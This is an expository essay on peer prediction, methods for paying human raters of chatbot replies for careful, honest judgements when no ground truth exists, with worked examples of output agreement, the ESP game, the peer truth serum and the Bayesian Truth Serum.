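# Paying human raters for agreement when there is no ground truth

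## The problem of paying for judgements that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to judge honestly and carefully when nobody can check their answers. Each rater's pay depends on how their answers relate to those of their peers, the other raters who judged the same items. The term "peer prediction" goes back to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) also calls the field "information elicitation without verification".

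Ground truth, a correct answer against which someone could check a rater's, can be missing for two reasons. It may not exist, and Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, give personal preferences as an example. Or it may exist but cost too much to observe, or lie far in the future. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, similarly distinguishes subjective from objective data. With subjective data, the requester (the person or company that commissions the work) wants to learn how opinions are distributed. With objective data, the requester wants the one true value. Rating chatbots involves both, since which of two replies has the more pleasant tone is subjective, while whether a reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine is objective, though it may take a pharmacist to settle it.

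### How human choices train a chatbot

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names the peer review of conference papers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as settings where ground truth is often missing. RLHF trains a model on human judgements of its outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls it the predominant method for aligning large language models.

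The company starts with a language model that it has already trained to imitate good answers. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the company fits a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

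Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. When the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to pick either reply, and when A scores 2.2 points higher, they pick it about 90% of the time. The company then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty is needed because the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, and training would otherwise reinforce replies that it wrongly scores highly. A common variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

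Companies also ask raters to mark individual replies, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that these marks are used to label training data, provide reward signals and evaluate finished models.

### Why careful reading does not pay

Suppose a company pays raters 30 cents for each reply they mark. A careful rater spends 90 seconds on a reply and earns $12 an hour, while one who skims it in 45 seconds earns $24. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) describes the same temptation in online piecework, where workers can raise their hourly rate by rushing through tasks.

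*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater's utility as the value of the payment minus an effort cost, which covers whatever makes careful work unpleasant, such as time, attention and tedium. The company cannot observe the rater's effort. If the payment is the same however hard the rater works, more effort only raises the effort cost, so the rater does best by keeping effort low. Many raters may still read carefully, and the paper describes current practice as relying on an "honor code" or on cumbersome checks by experts.

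Looking at the answers helps the requester less than one might expect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who compares two replies and takes care with probability η. When careful, the rater picks the first reply with probability p, the share of the whole population that would prefer it. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. The chance of picking the first reply is therefore

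ηp + (1 − η)/2.

If p is 0.9, a careful rater picks the first reply 90% of the time and a rater who flips a coin picks it 50% of the time, so a modest number of answers is enough to tell them apart. If p is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every value of η, so the answers can't be used to measure the rater's effort.

Many real comparisons are close calls. The same researchers estimated p for four preference datasets and calculated how many of a rater's answers an expert would have to inspect to tell whether the rater was fully committed. The expert would need 100 to 500 answers per rater on three of the datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most choices were clear. The researchers remark that a company that can afford that much expert checking could hire the experts to do the rating. They estimated p using existing preference models instead of polling people, so the exact numbers deserve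 some caution. But the calculation makes the expert's task easier than it would be in practice, because the test uses the true value of p, which no real expert knows.

The company also cannot judge a rater by how the trained model turns out, because training pools one rater's answers with those of many others and often with AI-generated data.

Suppose, in this model, that 90% of people prefer the first of two replies, and that raters take care 70% of the time and choose at random otherwise. The first reply then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of recorded choices. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.3. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but it underestimates how strongly people prefer the first reply.

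### Low effort, misreporting and honest disagreement

A set of answers can disappoint the requester in three ways. The first is low effort, where the rater never forms a useful judgement. The second is misreporting, where the rater forms a judgement but submits something else. The third is honest disagreement, where two raters read carefully and answer truthfully but still differ.

People misreport for different reasons. Witkowski and Parkes imagine a diner who keeps quiet about a good restaurant for fear that it will fill up. Faltings mentions internet customers who understate the quality of their connection to collect compensation. Rawat warns that raters in RLHF may be strategic or ideologically motivated. A rater who wants a chatbot to favour certain views has an obvious reason to distort the answers. The payment rule can also create a motive, since a rater who earns money by matching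 others may hide an unusual opinion.

When raters disagree honestly, the only fault is in the assumption that each item has one right answer. Oesterling and colleagues make a related distinction between three sources of disagreement over safety labels. The first is operational failure, where raters misunderstand or botch the task, for instance by judging a whole conversation when the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. The remedy is better training and quality control. The second is policy ambiguity, where the wording leaves room for interpretation. A ban on "offensive language", for example, does not settle whether a reply may quote such language to teach someone about it. This calls for clearer rules. The third is value pluralism, where people hold different views about what counts as harm, and the remedy is deliberation about whose views should count. They argue that the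 usual practice of taking a majority vote lumps all three together. They add that the line between ambiguity and pluralism often blurs, since clarifying a rule can mean choosing between values.

Evidence suggests that the third kind of disagreement matters in safety work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a collection of human safety ratings in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

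Money can plausibly change how hard raters work and whether they tell the truth. It cannot correct a misunderstanding that a rater is unaware of, and it should not be used to remove a real difference of opinion. This is a problem for any rule that pays for agreement, because a single mismatch with a peer looks the same whether the rater was careless or was careful and held a minority view.

### A worked example

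Suppose raters mark chatbot replies as "harmful" or "safe". Ten per cent of the replies are harmful, but the requester doesn't know which ones. A careful rater is right 80% of the time, both on harmful replies and on safe ones. Within each of these two groups, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

A rater looks at a reply and forms a private judgement, which researchers call a signal. The answer the rater hands in is the report, and a strategy is a rule for turning the signal into a report. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) singles out the truthful strategy, which always reports the signal, and uninformative strategies, under which the report does not depend on the signal. Marking everything "safe" and random guessing are both uninformative strategies.

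How often does a careful rater judge a reply "harmful"? Either the reply is harmful and the rater is right, or it is safe and the rater is wrong:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

So careful raters judge 26% of replies "harmful", although only 10% are. Most of those judgements are false alarms, because safe replies far outnumber harmful ones.

A rater's prior belief is what they think before looking at a reply, here that it has a 10% chance of being harmful. Their posterior belief is what they think afterwards. The rater judges 26% of all replies "harmful", and 8% of all replies are both judged "harmful" and really harmful, so the posterior chance of harm after a "harmful" judgement is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. After a "safe" judgement it is 0.02 / 0.74, or under 3%. A sensible rater who judges a reply "harmful" should therefore still think it is probably safe.

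A rater who reported "safe" every time would be right on 90% of items, against 80% for the careful rater, but the requester would learn nothing from those reports. The requester needs each rater's private judgement because independent judgements can be combined. If two raters independently judge a reply "harmful", the chance that it is harmful rises to 64%, and if three do, it rises to 88%.

By the same reasoning, two careful raters both judge 10% of items "harmful" (0.10 × 0.80² + 0.90 × 0.20² = 0.064 + 0.036) and both judge 58% "safe" (0.10 × 0.20² + 0.90 × 0.80² = 0.004 + 0.576). They disagree on the remaining 32%.

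| | Peer judges "harmful" | Peer judges "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater judges "harmful" | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Rater judges "safe" | 16% | 58% | 74% |

A rater can also use the table to work out what a peer probably thinks. Before the rater looks at the item, the probability that the peer judged it "harmful" is 0.26. It rises to 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.385 if the rater judges "harmful", and drops to 0.16 / 0.74 = 0.216 if the rater judges "safe". Looking at the item therefore gives a rater information about the peer as well as about the reply, and no comparison between raters could reward judgement without that link.

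The example also shows how hard it can be to detect a lazy rater. Zhang and colleagues model shirking as guessing according to the usual frequencies. Here the shirker marks 26% of replies "harmful" at random, so the totals look just like a careful rater's. In the earlier model, the shirker flips a coin and would be easy to spot, because they would mark 50% "harmful". Anyone who knows roughly how often "harmful" comes up can avoid that mistake.

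The example's 68% agreement rate is close to one found in practice, though it may seem low for careful people. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human raters' harmful-or-safe judgements matched a dataset's original labels on 72.5% of prompts. That figure compares raters with existing labels, not with each other, so it shows only that disagreement on this scale is realistic. The example also gives every reply the same 80%, whereas real items differ in difficulty. In the same data, raters changed "safe" labels to "harmful" more often on adversarial prompts, which people write to disguise a harmful purpose, than on ordinary ones (18.7% against 7.0%). The assumption that raters judge independently is less secure, since raters who share a blind spot will make the same mistakes and agree on them.

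### Paying for honest forecasts

If the truth did come out eventually, there would be a well-understood solution. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest on average when the forecast is honest. Faltings gives the quadratic rule as one of the best known:

score = 2p(o) − Σp²

Here p(o) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and Σp² is the sum of the squares of all stated probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. An honest forecast scores 2 × 0.7 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry, so the forecaster's expected score is 0.58. A forecast of certain rain scores 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.40. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way.

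Under the quadratic scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is 2Σqp − Σp², which equals Σq² − Σ(q − p)². The statement affects only the second term, Σ(q − p)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

The first term, Σq², grows as beliefs become sharper. Proper scoring rules can therefore pay for effort as well as honesty. As Frongillo and Waggoner note, they generally pay more on average for better information. In the example, suppose that the requester could later reveal which replies were harmful. A rater who never looked and always forecast 10% would average 0.82. A rater who read each reply and forecast 31% or 3% accordingly would average 0.85. Reading gains the rater only 0.03 points. If the rater values the effort of reading at 10 cents, the requester must pay more than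 $3.30 per point to make it worthwhile.

All this needs an outcome to score against. Peer prediction uses other raters' reports instead. Unlike the weather, those reports are chosen by people, so what pays best for one rater depends on what the others do. The standard tool for analysing such situations is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no rater gains by changing only his or her own. There can be more than one equilibrium. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching sides alone, and everyone driving on the left is another.

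Rating likewise has more than one equilibrium. In a truthful equilibrium, every rater makes the effort and reports their private judgement, and each finds this worthwhile because the others do it. In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports carry no information about the quality that the requester wanted judged. If raters earn money by matching and everyone marks every reply "safe", a rater who starts to read carefully does more work and gains nothing by it.

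## Paying raters who give the same answer

The simplest peer prediction rule is output agreement. Two raters judge the same item without communicating, and the requester pays each of them a fixed sum if their reports match and nothing if they differ. The requester doesn't need to know anything about the raters or how often each answer comes up. If answers can be nearly right, the requester can instead pay raters more the closer their reports are. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) give the example of two people who transcribe the same audio clip and earn less the more their transcripts differ.

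### The ESP game

The best-known use of output agreement is the ESP game, an online image-labelling game that von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. The game paired strangers at random and showed them the same image. Both typed words, without seeing each other's guesses, until they had one in common, then scored points and moved on to the next image. They had two and a half minutes for 15 images. Their only instruction was to "think like each other". Since they had nothing in common except the image, the easiest way to match was to type something about it.

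In the first four months, 13,630 people played and produced almost 1.3 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed a sample of 20 images, each with six of its labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people would have used 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. They thought fewer than 2% had nothing to do with the image.

The labels were accurate, but many were obvious. A player who recognises an oak does better to type "tree", because the partner may not know one tree from another. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) found that more than 10% of the labels were colours, and that 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". Players preferred "building" to "terraced house". The equilibrium analysis in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes) also supports the observation that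 players coordinate on words that take little effort.

Von Ahn and Dabbish had expected general words to come first, and they designed the game to rule them out. When a pair agreed on a word, it became a "taboo word" for that image, and later pairs could not type it, its singular or plural, or any phrase that contained it. With "man" and "picture" taboo, they had to find something more specific. A match also earned more points if the image had more taboo words (von Ahn, 2006, *Games with a Purpose*).

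Taboo words added variety, but they also revealed roughly what was in the image, so players could match without looking at it. Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played the game using only the taboo words, guessing other words that usually went with them. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and "truck" matched. The program found a match on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without taboo words.

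Von Ahn and Dabbish also considered that players might cheat together, for example if a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every image. Random pairing makes this harder, because a cheat will usually meet an honest partner. If many people joined in, the operators could notice that pairs were suddenly matching much faster, and then pair players with recordings of earlier games.

### When an honest answer is the likeliest match

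A rater who wants to match should give whichever answer the peer is most likely to give. If the peer is honest, this will be the rater's own judgement only when that judgement is self-dominating. A judgement x is self-dominating if a rater who holds it thinks a peer more likely to hold x than any other answer y:

P(peer judges x | rater judges x) > P(peer judges y | rater judges x)

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that output agreement has a truthful equilibrium when all judgements meet this condition, even if raters start with different beliefs. The condition is reasonable to assume when raters observe the same plain fact, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given time. It is less reasonable for product reviews, because a customer who dislikes a highly rated product may conclude that he got a bad one and still expect most other buyers to be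 satisfied.

The condition fails in the running example. A rater who judges a reply "harmful" will match an honest peer 38.5% of the time by saying "harmful" and 61.5% of the time by saying "safe". A rater who judges the reply "safe" also does better by saying "safe", which will match 78.4% of the time. So if peers are honest, a rater's best strategy is to say "safe" every time. A rater who does this earns 0.74 per reply on average, while an honest rater earns 0.68 and has to read the replies.

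How accurate would raters have to be for honesty to pay? A rater who judges "harmful" should expect a peer to agree only if the reply is more likely harmful than not, which means that correct alarms must outnumber false ones. If a share h of replies is harmful and raters are right with probability a, this requires

h × a > (1 − h) × (1 − a), which simplifies to h > 1 − a.

In other words, harmful replies must be more common than mistakes. If 10% of replies are harmful, raters would have to be right more than 90% of the time. This condition can be hard to meet in safety work, where the company may be looking for something rare. The company could raise the share of harmful replies by selecting suspicious ones in advance, but it would first need some way to recognise them.

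### What raters commonly know

According to Waggoner and Chen, output agreement draws out common knowledge, not necessarily private judgements. Common knowledge is what all the raters know, know that the others know, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen describe a rater's knowledge by the distinctions the rater can make. If both raters can tell dogs from everything else but only one can recognise a dachshund, it is common knowledge whether a picture shows a dog, but not whether it shows a dachshund. They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which raters give the correct answer according to their common knowledge and anyone who deviates loses money. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a more specific answer without assumptions about what the raters know.

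This helps to explain why the ESP game worked, since nearly everyone recognises a dog. But the guarantee is much less useful when raters make mistakes. In the running example, whatever one rater concludes, the other may have concluded the opposite. The raters' common knowledge about any particular reply is therefore only the general frequencies, and given only those, the best answer is always "safe". Output agreement can do better when judgements are self-dominating, but the requester then relies on an assumption about the raters.

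Waggoner and Chen also work through a case in which two raters reason about each other and end up ignoring what they both know. Their abstract example translates easily to safety rating. Suppose 40% of replies are safe, 35% are subtly harmful and 25% are blatantly harmful. One rater is an expert who recognises all harm but can't tell which harms a layperson would notice. The other is a layperson who notices only blatant harm.

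When the layperson notices nothing wrong, the reply is slightly more likely to be safe than subtly harmful (40% of all replies against 35%), so an honest layperson marks it "safe". An expert who sees harm can work out that the layperson will say "safe" 58% of the time, because 60% of replies are harmful and 35% are subtly harmful. The expert therefore marks every reply "safe" too. The layperson's best response is then to mark every reply "safe", including the blatantly harmful ones that both raters recognise, so the requester learns about none of the harmful replies.

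Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer when raters report an average, such as an estimate of yearly snowfall, and lose money according to the squared distance between their reports. They find no such guarantee for questions about the most likely value, which include choosing between "harmful" and "safe".

In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), the earlier, longer version of their paper, Waggoner and Chen trace the difficulty to expert knowledge. Suppose that a pharmacist notices a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply, and that the other raters are laypeople who cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one. The laypeople's reports will not depend on the dose, so any given report from the pharmacist will earn the same on average whether the dose is right or wrong. No payment based on the raters' reports can therefore give the pharmacist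 a financial reason to tell the two apart. Zhang and Chen prove a general version of this in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (2014). If two different judgements lead a rater to the same beliefs about what every peer has judged, no payment rule can give the rater a strict reason to report them differently, even if the requester knows exactly how the raters' judgements are related.

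The obvious remedy is to pair pharmacists with other pharmacists. Waggoner and Chen point out that common knowledge belongs to a particular group, so a group of experts can have more of it. Von Ahn and Dabbish similarly suggested adding "theme rooms" to the ESP game for players with a shared interest. They noted that students at a university might label photographs of the faculty with names, where other players would type "man" or "woman".

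Minority opinions are harder to elicit by paying for agreement. Suppose everyone knows that 20% of raters find a certain joke harmful and 80% do not. A rater in the minority matches a random peer 20% of the time by answering honestly and 80% of the time by hiding their opinion. The company could pair raters who are likely to share a view, but it would have to know in advance which characteristics predict agreement, and people with the same background often disagree.

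Waggoner and Chen view consensus more favourably. They argue that in paid online piecework it may be hard to tell private information from noise, and that agreement is then a form of validation. This is a fair argument for image labels, where an answer that nobody else gives is often a mistake, but it is weaker when a company wants to find out which replies offend only some people.

### Paying more for rarer answers

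If raters drift towards common answers, the requester can pay more for rare ones. Google, which ran the most popular version of the ESP game, awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was. Robertson and colleagues found that this scale made little difference. In 95% of cases, their program chose the same first word when it aimed for the most points as when it aimed for the most matches. They proposed a steeper scale on which a match would earn −log₂(p) points, where p is the predicted probability of the word.

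The running example shows how much more a rare answer should pay. Suppose peers are honest and a match on "harmful" pays w times as much as a match on "safe". A rater who judges "harmful" will say so only if 0.385 × w is greater than 0.615, so w must be above 1.6. A rater who judges "safe" will say so only if 0.784 is greater than 0.216 × w, so w must be below about 3.6. Under output agreement, w is 1, which is too low. The logarithmic scale would pay 1.94 for "harmful" and 0.43 for "safe", making w about 4.5, which is so high that raters would do best to call everything harmful.

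Faltings and colleagues solve this with a rule that they call the peer truth serum. A rater whose report x matches a peer's earns

1 / R(x),

where R(x) is the prior frequency of x, meaning how often raters give that answer overall. A mismatch earns 0. In the example, a match on "harmful" pays 1/0.26 = 3.85 and a match on "safe" pays 1/0.74 = 1.35, so w is about 2.8. With honest peers, a rater can expect the following:

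| Private judgement | Expected pay for reporting "harmful" | Expected pay for reporting "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.385 × 3.85 = 1.48 | 0.615 × 1.35 = 0.83 |
| "Safe" | 0.216 × 3.85 = 0.83 | 0.784 × 1.35 = 1.06 |

Honest raters earn the most in both rows. An honest rater averages 0.26 × 1.48 + 0.74 × 1.06, or about 1.17 per reply. A rater who always says "harmful" matches 26% of the time and earns 0.26 × 3.85 = 1. A rater who always says "safe" earns 0.74 × 1.35 = 1, and one who guesses at random also averages 1. Dividing by the frequency exactly cancels the advantage of choosing a popular answer. The requester can subtract 1 from every payment so that raters who don't read the replies earn nothing on average.

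Reading a reply is therefore worth 0.17 points. If a rater values the effort at 10 cents, as in the earlier example, the requester must pay about 60 cents per point to make reading worthwhile, which comes to about 70 cents per reply on average.

The peer truth serum requires judgements to be self-predicting rather than self-dominating. A judgement is self-predicting if a peer is more likely to hold it when the rater holds it than when the rater holds any other. "Harmful" passes this test in the running example (38.5% against 21.6%). With only two possible answers, it is enough that raters' judgements are positively correlated. Faltings and colleagues also allow raters to differ in how strongly a judgement changes their beliefs.

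The rule protects some minority judgements, but not all. In the running example, a rater who judges "harmful" expects to be outnumbered and still does better by saying so. But the rater who objects to the joke knows that only 20% of raters agree with him. He can expect to earn 0.20 × 3.85 = 0.77 if he reports honestly and 0.80 × 1.35 = 1.08 if he hides his opinion. He earns more by reporting honestly only if he expects more than 26% of peers to agree, the overall frequency of "harmful" reports.

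The requester also has to get R roughly right. In the example, honest answers earn raters the most as long as the frequency set for "harmful" is between 21.6% and 38.5%. A requester could easily make the mistake of using the share of replies that really are harmful (10%) instead of the share that raters judge to be harmful. A match on "harmful" would then pay 10 and a match on "safe" would pay 1.11, so raters would do best to mark everything "harmful". Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because two raters with different prior beliefs can make different judgements and still reach the same expectations about their peers. Under any payment rule, the same report would then be the most profitable for both. Faltings and colleagues use this to prove that no rule that collects only the raters' answers can make honesty the best strategy for every possible set of prior beliefs.

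Their solution is to estimate R from past reports and publish it after every round. If R is too low for some answer, raters gain by giving that answer too often, which brings R closer to its proper value. Faltings and colleagues call such reports "helpful" because, under their assumptions, the recorded frequencies still end up correct. Correct frequencies are enough for an opinion poll, but a company that trains a reward model needs a judgement of each reply, so it can't use reports that raters make only to correct the overall frequencies.

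Zhang and colleagues note that a rater who always gives the rarest answer is more likely to get the highest score than an honest rater. In the example, an honest rater earns 3.85 on 10% of replies, while a rater who always says "harmful" earns it on 26%. Always saying "harmful" earns less on average, but a rater might still prefer it if the company paid a bonus only for high scores.

These calculations assume that peers are honest. If R stays fixed at the prior frequencies and every rater always says "harmful", every report matches and each rater earns 3.85 per reply, more than three times the 1.17 that honest raters earn. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because a rater who switches to "safe" will match no one and earn 0. If everyone says "safe", each rater earns 1.35, which is also more than honest raters earn. If the requester keeps updating R from the reports, the payment for an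 answer that everyone gives falls towards 1, but raters who coordinate can collect the higher payments until R reflects their reports.

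## Scoring answers by predictions of what other raters say

Output agreement and the peer truth serum pay raters for matching a peer. But a rater's answer also implies a forecast of the peer's answer. In the running example, a rater who judges a reply "harmful" thinks there is a 38.5% chance that a peer will report "harmful", while a rater who judges it "safe" puts that chance at 21.6%. Anyone who knows these figures can work out the forecast from the rater's answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; in print 2005) scores this forecast instead of the match.

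### Turning an answer into a forecast

The rater hands in only an answer. The requester looks up the forecast that goes with it, picks a peer, and scores the forecast against the peer's report with a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, the scores in the running example are:

| Rater's report | Implied chance that the peer says "harmful" | Score if the peer says "harmful" | Score if the peer says "safe" |
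|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 38.5% | 0.243 | 0.704 |
| "Safe" | 21.6% | −0.229 | 0.907 |

If peers are honest, a rater who judges "harmful" has an expected score of 0.385 × 0.243 + 0.615 × 0.704 = 0.527 for reporting "harmful" and 0.385 × (−0.229) + 0.615 × 0.907 = 0.470 for reporting "safe". A rater who judges "safe" expects 0.661 for honesty and 0.604 for lying. Raters don't need to do this arithmetic if they trust the requester to do it correctly.

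Honest reports give raters a better expected score because a false report makes the requester score the rater on a forecast the rater doesn't believe. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the rater's belief, so a rater who must choose from a short list of forecasts does best with the one closest to that belief.

A rater who says "harmful" scores more when the peer disagrees, which may look odd, but the rater's best answer depends only on the differences within each column. Saying "harmful" rather than "safe" gains the rater 0.471 if the peer says "harmful" and loses 0.202 if the peer says "safe". The requester can subtract a different amount from each column without changing the rater's best answer, because the rater has no influence on the peer's report. If the requester subtracts enough to make every mismatch pay zero, only matches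 are paid, and a match on "harmful" earns 2.3 times as much as a match on "safe". That ratio is within the range of 1.6 to 3.6 that makes honesty pay in the example.

The method works with any number of possible answers, provided that different judgements lead a rater to predict different answers from the peer. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance. They show that it fails only by coincidence when items of different quality produce different patterns of judgements. They assume that all raters perceive items the same way, so their result doesn't cover a pharmacist whose peers can't tell one dose from another.

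Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves honesty optimal, so the requester can increase the payments until careful work is worth the effort. In the example, a rater who never reads does best by always answering "safe", which averages 0.611, while an honest reader averages 0.626, a difference of just under 0.015 points. If reading costs the rater 10 cents' worth of effort, the requester has to pay about $6.80 per point. With mismatches set to zero, the average payment is about $1.12 per reply, compared with 70 cents under the peer truth serum. The peer truth serum is cheaper because a rater who never reads earns equally little from either constant answer, whereas here "safe" remains a fairly good guess.

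Higher stakes can also outweigh a rater's private interest in the result. In this example, a false report in either direction loses the rater 0.057 points, so a rater who would pay 50 cents to have a reply marked the wrong way will be honest only if a point is worth more than about $8.80. The requester has to guess how strong such interests are, and Miller and colleagues note that stakes high enough to overcome them may also draw more effort than the requester wants.

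They compare the quadratic rule with two others and find that none is clearly best. One is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by ln p(o), the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When raters' errors follow a bell curve, payments under this rule vary less for a given level of effort. But scores have no lower limit, since the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

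These calculations assume that raters care only about their average pay. A rater who dislikes risk might alter a report slightly to avoid a bad score. The requester can average the scores from several peers to reduce the role of luck, or let the score determine the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize.

Raters can also report one after another. The requester scores each rater against the next, and later raters can see what earlier ones said. But the last rater has no successor and so no financial reason to be honest. The second-to-last rater then has no reliable peer, and each earlier rater loses the incentive to be honest in turn, back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the final raters in a ring, for example the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and hiding their reports until all three have reported.

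With at least three raters, the requester can also charge each rater the score of another rater whose score they can't affect. Payments then add up to zero, so the raters as a group can't gain by colluding. Without this charge, raters who all mark everything "safe" score 0.907 each, well above the honest average.

### What the requester has to know

To fill in the two forecasts, the requester has to know how often replies are harmful and how often raters judge them correctly. The raters must share the requester's beliefs about both rates, or the requester will score them on forecasts they don't accept. Researchers call these shared starting beliefs a common prior.

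Suppose the requester wrongly thinks that 30% of replies are harmful, when the true figure is 10%. The forecasts in the table become 57.9% for a "harmful" report and 25.8% for a "safe" one. A rater who judges "harmful" still expects 38.5% of peers to agree, which is closer to 25.8% than to 57.9%. Every rater now earns more by saying "safe", whatever they judged, so the requester learns nothing. If the requester instead assumes 20%, the forecasts are 50% and 23.5%, and raters still earn more by reporting honestly.

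Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without the payments, the requester didn't need the payments, and if they didn't rate honestly, their ratings will give the wrong prior. Witkowski and Parkes regard the need for a common, known prior as the main obstacle to using the method, and in 2012 they knew of nobody who had applied it. A company could avoid the circularity by paying raters it trusts to judge a sample, but it would need to repeat this whenever the kind of reply or the group of raters changed.

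A requester with accurate averages may still know less than the rater about a particular item. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a review panel who also knows some computer science. She can guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal, and she may misreport her own opinion to move the requester's forecast toward that guess. They suggest asking her separately how good the proposal looks from each discipline. A requester could similarly ask raters whether a chatbot's reply is harmful and whether it looks harmful at first glance.

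No rule that collects only answers can make honesty the best strategy for every possible prior, so the requester has to find out more about what raters believe. Witkowski and Parkes ask each rater to forecast a peer's judgement twice, once before seeing the item and once after. In the running example, the forecast of "harmful" starts at 26%. The requester infers that the rater judged the item "harmful" if the forecast rises and "safe" if it falls. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in both forecasts, and raters can hold different priors. The method handles only yes-or-no judgements, and the requester must collect the first forecast before the rater sees the item. This is possible on a rating platform, but not in a poll about opinions people already hold.

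### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The requester doesn't need to know the prior, because raters reveal what they expect. The peer truth serum, despite its similar name, doesn't ask for predictions.

Each rater receives the sum of two scores. The information score rewards the answer:

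information score = ln(x / ȳ)

Here x is the share of raters who gave the same answer, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, so low predictions pull it down more than they would an ordinary average.) The score is positive if the answer turns out to be more common than the raters collectively predicted. The prediction score rewards the forecast:

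prediction score = Σ x ln(y / x)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and y is the rater's prediction for each. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction gets a negative score.

Now suppose a very large number of honest raters judge each reply in the running example. Those who judge "harmful" predict that 38.5% of raters will say "harmful", and those who judge "safe" predict 21.6%. What happens depends on the reply:

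| | Reply is harmful | Reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who say "harmful" | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions of that share | 34.3% | 24.3% |
| Information score for saying "harmful" | 0.85 | −0.19 |
| Information score for saying "safe" | −1.17 | 0.07 |

A rater who judges a reply "harmful" thinks there is a 31% chance that it really is harmful. They expect a score of 0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × (−0.19), or about 0.13, for honestly answering "harmful", and 0.31 × (−1.17) + 0.69 × 0.07, or about −0.31, for answering "safe". A rater who judges the reply "safe" expects 0.04 for saying so and −0.17 for answering "harmful".

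The first rater still expects to be in the minority, but the pull towards the majority disappears because everyone's predictions already account for the popularity of "safe". This leaves only the information in the rater's own judgement. Having judged the reply "harmful", the rater expects 38.5% of others to have done the same. But the rater also expects many others to have judged it "safe" and predicted that only 21.6% would answer "harmful". The average prediction for "harmful" will therefore probably be too low, at about 27%. By the same reasoning, the rater expects others to overestimate how common "safe" will be.

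According to Prelec, this removes all bias in favour of consensus, even for people who believe that they hold a minority view. Under output agreement or the peer truth serum, a rater who is among the 20% who find the joke harmful loses money by saying so. If everyone knows that the share is exactly 20%, the Bayesian Truth Serum gives an information score of ln(0.20 / 0.20) = 0 for "harmful" and ln(0.80 / 0.80) = 0 for "safe", so the rater neither loses nor gains by being honest. Raters gain from honesty only if holding an opinion leads them to expect it to be at least slightly more common than others expect.

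The two scores add up to zero across all raters. In the example, honest raters average 0.059 on information and −0.059 on prediction. The requester can pay a fixed fee on top, and the raters can't increase the total, even if they all collude. A rater who doesn't read, says "safe" and predicts 26% averages −0.128. Reading therefore raises a rater's average score by 0.128 points, and a requester would have to pay about 78 cents per point to cover 10 cents' worth of effort.

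Prelec's guarantee is again an equilibrium result. It assumes that the other raters are honest and that all raters start from the same prior.

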